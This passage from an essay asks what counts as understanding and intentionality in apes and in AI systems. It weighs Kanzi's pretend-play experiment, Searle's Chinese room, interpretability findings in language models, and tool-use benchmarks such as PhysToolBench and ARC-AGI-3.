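The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests a different explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi had learned to point to cups with something in them. When both cups looked empty, he may have chosen the one nobody had tipped out, in case it held something he couldn't see. The experiment with real juice doesn't rule this out, since anyone would prefer juice they can see to juice that might be there. To test this explanation, the experimenters could have pretended to empty both cups and then to refill one. Gómez's explanation would give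 Kanzi no reason to prefer either cup, but if he was following the game, he should choose the refilled one.

Others accept the result but think it falls short of pretending. Michael Tomasello told the Associated Press that he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself (KSL, *Can apes play pretend?*). Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist, points out that two-year-olds routinely make up their own pretend actions, such as drinking from empty cups. These are fair objections to calling Kanzi's imagination childlike. But people can follow a recipe without being able to invent one, so the objections matter less to whether Kanzi could follow what somebody else was doing.

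### Was Kanzi typical?

Kanzi's upbringing was so unusual that we may learn little from his abilities about what wild bonobos do. Lyn and Christopher argue that apes like him are still valuable because researchers can raise apes with language, while it would be unethical to raise children without it. If an ape raised this way learns to use symbols flexibly, its species must have the biological capacity to do so, and we can ask what kind of environment brings it out.

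This argument works for the capacity to learn, but not for abilities that learning produces. Other bonobos may also be able to follow a pretend game, and Kanzi's training may have given him a way to show that he could. Or he may have gained the ability itself from years of treating patterns on a board as bananas and juice. Miquel Llorente, a psychologist at the University of Girona, calls Kanzi a "genius" who shows how far bonobos can go rather than what the average one does.

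There are stories of apes pretending without having learned lexigrams. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* reports that Viki, a chimpanzee raised in a human home, pulled an imaginary toy along by an imaginary string when she was 18 months old and even pretended it had got stuck. Wild female chimpanzees sometimes carry sticks as if carrying babies. But Viki had lived with people too, and a young chimpanzee might carry a stick because it is pleasant to hold.

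Kanzi's use of symbols could sometimes be evidence about all bonobos. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* describes an experiment in which researchers played him the calls of other bonobos and let him choose among lexigrams for feelings, such as "scare", and for things, such as "snake" and "food". The alarm calls seemed to bring both a feeling and a thing to mind, but the food calls didn't. If alarm calls do this for other bonobos, they do more than trigger an urge to flee. But Kanzi had spent decades around people who named things for him, and he may have learned to connect alarm calls with snakes in a way that other bonobos don't.

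Kanzi died in March 2025, aged 44. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to study other apes, including some without his training in language. The tea party test wouldn't require lexigrams, only apes that had learned to point to a cup with juice in it. If such apes also chose the cup that still held pretend juice, it would be hard to attribute Kanzi's success to his symbols. If they chose at random, they might lack his ability, or they might not see why anyone would ask them about an empty cup.

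## What would an artificial system have to show?

Unlike apes and dogs, a *language model*, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has words but no obvious needs. Companies make these models by training a program on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Donald Davidson doubted that a dog knows enough about trees to have a belief about an oak. A language model can produce sentences saying that trees grow, need water and can burn, but it has never dealt with a tree as a dog does when it chases an animal up one.

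If being able to explain were enough for understanding, a chatbot that can explain why a fishing probe has to bend would understand probes better than any chimpanzee. If understanding depends on having needs, the chatbot might not understand them at all. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a similar split between people who credit language models with human-like abilities and those who see only shallow pattern matching. The two sides also disagree about what language and thought are.

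### What each view would ask of a machine

John Haugeland, who thought animals have only "ersatz" intentionality, complained that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, explains that he was thinking of stories about guilt, shame or embarrassment. To translate such a story well, a translator has to see why the events were embarrassing. Haugeland thought that seeing this requires a sense of oneself as someone who can be hurt in that way.

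His argument works better for understanding embarrassment than for understanding tools. Someone who has never felt ashamed might miss the point of a story about shame but still see that a hammer is too light for the job. A sheep presumably doesn't get embarrassed either, but it could lose its life to a wolf. For tools and food, it seems fairer to ask whether the machine has anything to lose than whether it can feel embarrassed.

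A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low. It tells chargers from other things, rather as a hungry dog tells food from other things. But if it gets stuck under a sofa and runs flat, its owner can charge it a month later and it will work as before, whereas a dog that finds no food dies. Mark Okrent thinks that even a bacterium has ends of its own because it has to deal with its surroundings to stay alive. A machine would come closer to this if it had to find its own energy and repair its own parts, and broke down for good if it failed to do so. To find out whether a machine was like this, we would have to examine how it keeps going rather than ask it questions.

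Susan Hurley's conditions are easier for a machine to meet, since they concern flexible means and ends. Suppose someone asks an *AI agent*, a language model that can operate other software, to book a train and a hotel for a meeting in Leeds. The trains are full, so it books a coach. Then an email arrives saying the meeting will be online. An agent that cancels the coach and doesn't book the hotel is treating the bookings as means to the meeting, much as a bird that has eaten enough might stop bending wire.

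A person can adopt someone else's goal as her own, as a carpenter does when she puts up shelves she will never use, perhaps for the money. So even if the agent has no use for the meeting, it doesn't follow that the meeting matters only to the user, as the coins in a coin sorter matter only to the shopkeeper. Someone who thinks the agent hasn't adopted the user's goal needs to say what it lacks that the carpenter has. The most likely answer is that the agent has nothing to gain or lose.

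For causal understanding, John Campbell would want the machine to grasp how a tool's length or stiffness affects the result, and James Woodward would want to know whether it can learn what causes what from events that nobody brought about. It is hard to find a problem that is new to the machine. A language model may have processed thousands of descriptions of people bending wire into hooks. Suggesting a hook would then be weak evidence of understanding, just as Betty the crow's hook would have been if she had spent years watching people make them. A better test would use objects or rules that nobody has written about.

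Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom would ask the machine to give reasons and answer for them. Language models are far ahead of apes here, since they can defend a claim or withdraw it. But a chatbot that backs down at every objection, however bad, isn't answering for its claims. We could give it one good objection and one bad one to see whether it tells them apart. We should also check that its stated reason affected its choice. If it says it chose the long stick because the hole is deep, it should choose a shorter one when the hole is shallow and space is tight.

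### A man in a room, and then in a robot

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in Chinese symbols, which mean nothing to him, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he is running a program. According to the *robot reply*, the computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he received would come from its camera, and some he passed back would move its arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still only be matching shapes.

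Searle is right that the man wouldn't understand, but this may not tell us whether the robot does. If the robot fetches a heavier hammer for a longer nail and wedges the head when it comes loose, it is doing what Heidegger's carpenter does. No single part of the carpenter's brain knows what a hammer is for either. Searle would say her brain has causal powers that produce intentionality, and a program alone doesn't. He allows that a machine made of other materials might have these powers, and leaves that question to science. But until someone can say what the powers are, we can't use his argument to test the robot.

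### Patterns inside the program

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or instances are connected. They look for signs of this in the internal workings of language models and distinguish three levels of understanding.

The lowest level is having something like a concept. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When they set the pattern's strength to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected what Claude said.

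At the next level, a model connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of the current state of things. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers could work out from its internal activity which discs were where. Beckmann and Queloz borrow a comparison with a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people calling out their moves, and starts calling out legal moves itself. If we found that the crow had laid out seeds to match the board, and that moving the seeds changed its calls, we would have good reason to think it was keeping track of the game.

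The highest level is grasping a principle. Another small model learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, the way we add hours on a clock, so that 55 plus 71 makes 13. At first it memorised the examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen, but after much more training it got nearly all of them right. Researchers who examined and disabled parts of the model found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle.

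Nobody has evidence like this about an ape's idea of a probe. But Beckmann and Queloz also found reasons for caution. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of its final digits. Models often use good methods and crude shortcuts at the same time, and sometimes the shortcuts determine the answer. For example, a model can have a mechanism that evaluates logical arguments correctly and still tend to reject a valid argument because its premises are absurd. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overruling their shortcuts and looking for one simple explanation.

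Hurley was willing to call an animal rational however messy its brain was. Beckmann and Queloz are less willing to judge a language model by its behaviour, because it can store so many answers and shortcuts that success alone doesn't show how it succeeded. They require the right kind of internal organisation, which a model could have without having needs. On one view they describe, a model could still be wrong by a standard of its own, because training selects internal patterns for what they do. A pattern whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge would then be in error if it represented something else. This resembles the biological norm for a frog's snap, except that a frog that keeps snapping at pellets will starve, while a model loses nothing by its mistake once training is over.

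### "It answered my question"

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, don't think we need to look inside the machine. Their argument is roughly:

1. We can observe that language models understand and answer questions.
2. Anything that does this very probably has knowledge, beliefs, goals and intentions as well.
3. So language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

They don't claim that models are conscious, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their view as neutral on that question. They also treat good answers as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in, so the Chinese room doesn't worry them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him, and the fact that an innocent person could conceivably have been found in the same position doesn't help him much.

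Cappelen and Dever accept that language models never get hungry but think this matters little. Someone with a rare condition that stopped her feeling hunger would still be a person. But she would still need food and would die without it. A language model has no such need, so the comparison doesn't answer someone who thinks understanding begins with needs.

Animal research also gives us a reason to be careful with step 1. Anyone who watched the pigeon Jack peck "WHAT COLOR?" and Jill peck a letter in reply could have said that Jill answered his question. Epstein and his colleagues had trained every step. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we know about Jill's training, and that she could only "talk" about three colours, while ChatGPT can take up almost any subject. That difference is very large, but once we appeal to it, we are asking how far the ability extends and what explains it, which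 goes beyond observing that something answered a question.

An answer can also be meaningful even if whatever produced it doesn't understand it, just as an exit sign is meaningful but understands nothing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy has built-in assumptions about human beings, but finds that they leave some important questions unexplored.

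The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more sceptical. Beckmann and Queloz cite her 2025 argument that language models work by combining "heuristics", or rules of thumb, and so lack true intelligence. Such critics point out that models have had trouble discovering new rules on the spot, so their criterion is solving problems that training didn't prepare the model for. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a model can understand a principle it learned in training even if it is bad at finding new ones. This seems right, since most people who understand long division would never have invented it. Mitchell's criticism is easier to test than Searle's and Haugeland's, though, because we can give models new problems.

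### A virtual arena with green balls

Some of these tests come directly from research on animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a simulated arena in which researchers can run experiments from animal psychology on computer programs. The program controls a small ball and tries to reach green or yellow balls. To do so, it may have to go round a wall, remember where a ball rolled out of sight or, in the hardest set of tasks, use a tool.

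In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put three language models in the arena. At each step, a model received a picture of what was in front of it and typed commands to turn or move, and it could also write out its reasoning. The models attempted 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already done, and the children did better. These were 2024 models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. But the design is good, because the model has to act and then deal with what happens.

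The green balls stand in for food, and the program receives a "health" figure that falls over time. Running out of health only ends the round. The arena can show whether a program uses a ramp or a block as a means to an end, but not whether anything is food for the program.

### Choosing a tool from a picture

Researchers more often show a model a picture of some objects and ask which ones it would use. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models this way with over 1,000 pictures. Some problems only required knowing, for example, that knives cut vegetables. Others required noticing that a plunger was cracked or that a coin could turn a screw. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, with 62% overall, while five people scored between 88% and 93%.

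GPT-5 got 90% of the easy problems right, but only 46% of those that required an improvised tool and 37% of those in which a tool might be unusable. People got at least 90% of this last kind right. This is a serious weakness in GPT-5, because noticing that a tool has failed is some of the best evidence that an ape takes it as a tool. A small model called Prismatic-7B scored highest of the models on the problems with possibly unusable tools, at 56%, but when the researchers read its reasoning, they found it answered "None" almost regardless of the picture. Similarly, the capuchin Rb succeeded with the trap tube by following a simple rule.

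In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set harder problems, in which a model had to pick all the tools for a job and put them in order. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 21% exactly right. In many of their errors, the models chose a tool with a similar function to the right one, and Ma and colleagues conclude that models lack practical common sense about tools. But a human tester got only 38% right overall and 75% on jobs they knew well, so much of the difficulty lay in knowing specialised trades. Gemini models also helped write the problems and check the answers, which may have given Gemini 3.1 Pro an advantage over the other models.

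The newest results come from *ToolDex* (Elmoghany, Li and colleagues, 2026), which recorded people using ordinary and improvised tools at a table. Each model was shown the scene and listed every tool that might do the job. For GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models, the list included the tool the person had used in 80% of cases. We can't compare this directly with the 62% on PhysToolBench. A model could improve its score by listing more tools, but it got no credit for a sensible alternative that the person hadn't chosen. For example, several models suggested crushing nuts with a rolling pin instead of a mortar and pestle, which would work well.

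Knowing which tool to use is also different from being able to use it. When Elmoghany and colleagues asked models to plan a tool's movements, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 correctly went to the mortar and pestle but left out the repeated grinding. They also compared ways of training robot hands. Copying a person's recorded movements succeeded 14% of the time on average, while the best method, which let the robot learn by trial and error, succeeded 55% of the time. With that method, the robot scooped up nuts on 67% of attempts with a ladle but only 31% with a scooper. So a robot can have some practical skill that doesn't transfer well to a similar tool, and a language model can name the right tool without being able to use it.

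### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes much closer to giving a machine something new to it than pictures of hammers and ladles do. According to the foundation's own report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the games are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a player that sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few controls, such as arrows or clicks. Nobody tells it what the shapes are, what the controls do or how to finish a level. It might press an arrow, see a shape move, and then find that touching another shape opens a gap. Later levels keep the same basic rules but add new objects and obstacles.

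The scoring also discourages blind trial and error. As *VISTA* (2026) describes it, a player gets full credit for a level if it needs no more actions than people playing for the first time, less credit if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A score of 100% means that the model finished the levels and, on balance, used no more actions than people did.

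This is strong evidence that language models can discover new rules on the spot. A model that learns what a control does by trying it, then uses it to reach a goal, has learned a causal connection from its own actions. If it applies that connection in a level with a different layout, it is doing more than repeating a sequence that worked. It may still know little about physical tools, since a coloured square has no weight or stiffness. Chimpanzees have shown almost the opposite pattern, in that they could learn to use real strings as a guide to food but not equally reliable pictures of strings.

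The difference between 70.3% and 100% also needs explaining. The software around a model, known as its *harness*, controls what the model remembers, which other programs it can use and how it plans. A harness could do some of the thinking for the model, or it could just remove an obstacle, as the finger holes did for chimpanzees in the trap problem. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an attempt to remove a different obstacle by turning the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text. People had been more efficient than the models in the original games, but they lost that advantage in the text versions. This suggests that some of the models' difficulty had been with seeing the grid, although some of the puzzles depended on space and couldn't be fully reproduced in text.

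The player in these games has to work out what counts as winning, which goes beyond choosing a tool for a job somebody has described. But it has nothing to lose if it fails, so even a perfect score doesn't bear on Haugeland's complaint. The score also doesn't show whether the player can answer for its reasons. To test this, we could ask why it pressed a particular control, then change the rule it mentions and see whether it stops pressing it.

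### One standard for apes and machines

Searle readily credits apes and dogs with intentionality because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. He would assume that a robot had intentionality too if it behaved like a person, but only until he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

It is fair to count an ape's similarity to us as evidence that it understands. A child and a chimpanzee who both turn a tool round have similar brains, inherited from common ancestors, so what explains the child's behaviour may well explain the chimpanzee's. A language model has a very different history. But similarity is only a reason to expect understanding before we have looked closely, and being able to explain how a machine works is not a reason to deny that it understands. Tracing every step from a chimpanzee's eyes to her hand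 would not show that she never took the stem as a probe.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) proposes that people who study AI should learn from research on animals. One lesson is that the same standard may require different controls. Tests of apes need to rule out habits learned through rewards, while the main worry with a language model is that the answer was already in its training text. Researchers should also be as careful about failures as about successes. Three-year-olds fail the trap tube, but researchers don't conclude from this that they know nothing about holes. Similarly, a model that misreads a photograph may still understand what a cracked plunger can't do.

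A critic should also apply the same standard to animals and machines. If he says a chatbot can't understand a hammer because it has no needs, he can't dismiss the ape, who does have needs, just because she can't explain her probe, unless he thinks understanding requires both having needs and being able to give reasons. Haugeland came close to this view, and he was consistent, since he denied understanding to both computers and dogs.
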